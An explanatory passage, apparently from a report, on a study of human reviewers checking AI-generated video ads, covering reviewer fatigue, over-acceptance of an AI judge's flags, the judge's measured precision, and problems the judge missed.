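In the study of video ads, the reviewers answered six set questions about the product, scene quality, pronunciation, script, sound and captions. One of them later reviewed 60 of the ads again, with the same questions but with the judges' findings hidden. This reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The later ads weren't simply better, because the same person had marked 61%, 50% and 59% of scenes in these three sets when the findings were visible. The set questions didn't keep this reviewer looking as hard, though this is only one person.

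Judging before seeing the machine's verdict addresses a different problem. It should keep reviewers from being led by the machine and preserve a record of their independent judgement. This is simple when the machine is judging someone else's work, but if the machine produced the work, reviewers may have to solve the whole problem before reading its answer, which removes much of the reason for using AI.

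The ads also show why an independent first judgement may not be enough. Two reviewers who had not seen the machine's findings marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. Among reviewers who had seen the findings, the majority marked it as wrong in 58% of scenes. If most of the extra marks were correct, reviewers judging alone would miss many errors and would need to see the findings afterwards.

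### AI that flags problems

Flags from an AI judge could help reviewers regardless of what causes the decline, because they point to possible faults even when reviewers' attention has slipped. But reviewers may accept flags without checking them. In the study of ads, they accepted 75% of the judge's findings about the product. In a separate test, only 46% of the judge's flags were correct, so reviewers seem to have accepted many false findings.

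The judge was tested on a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing its output. They had marked 29 as defective. The judge flagged 26 of those 29, but also 30 of the 91 sound scenes, so 26 of its 56 flags were right. It flagged 47% of scenes in this test and 70% in the main review. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the ads in the main review probably contained more defects, which would make more of the flags correct.

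A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the judge still flagged 90% of defective scenes and 33% of sound ones. If p is the share of scenes that were defective, then

0.90p + 0.33(1 − p) = 0.70

which makes p about 0.65. The judge's precision would then be 0.90 × 0.65 / 0.70, or about 84%. Reviewers who accepted 75% of its findings would, if anything, have been too sceptical.

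But the judge may have flagged more scenes that were sound in the main review, perhaps because these products were harder to judge. If its precision was still 0.46, nearly two in five of the findings that reviewers accepted must have been wrong. The comparison is also inexact because the acceptance rate counts findings while precision counts scenes, and the test left out 26 scenes that the labellers disagreed on.

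Reviewers rejected 153 of 187 flags about pronunciation. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on products, but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings. This suggests that they were judging the findings rather than accepting them all, though they could still have trusted the subtler ones too much. Nobody had independently labelled the scenes in the main review, so Agarwaal and colleagues can't say how many of the extra marks were right.

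Reviewers also took time to check flags. The median review lasted 4.1 minutes with findings and 2.9 without, but the extra time alone doesn't explain the difference in marks. When reviewers without findings took at least 4.1 minutes, they still marked the product wrong in only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority who had reviewed the same ads with findings.

Reviewers in this study found script problems in 88 reviews, and in 60 of those the AI judge had flagged nothing wrong with the script. Having people check only what the AI flags might save a company time, but here it would have missed the script problems in those 60 reviews.
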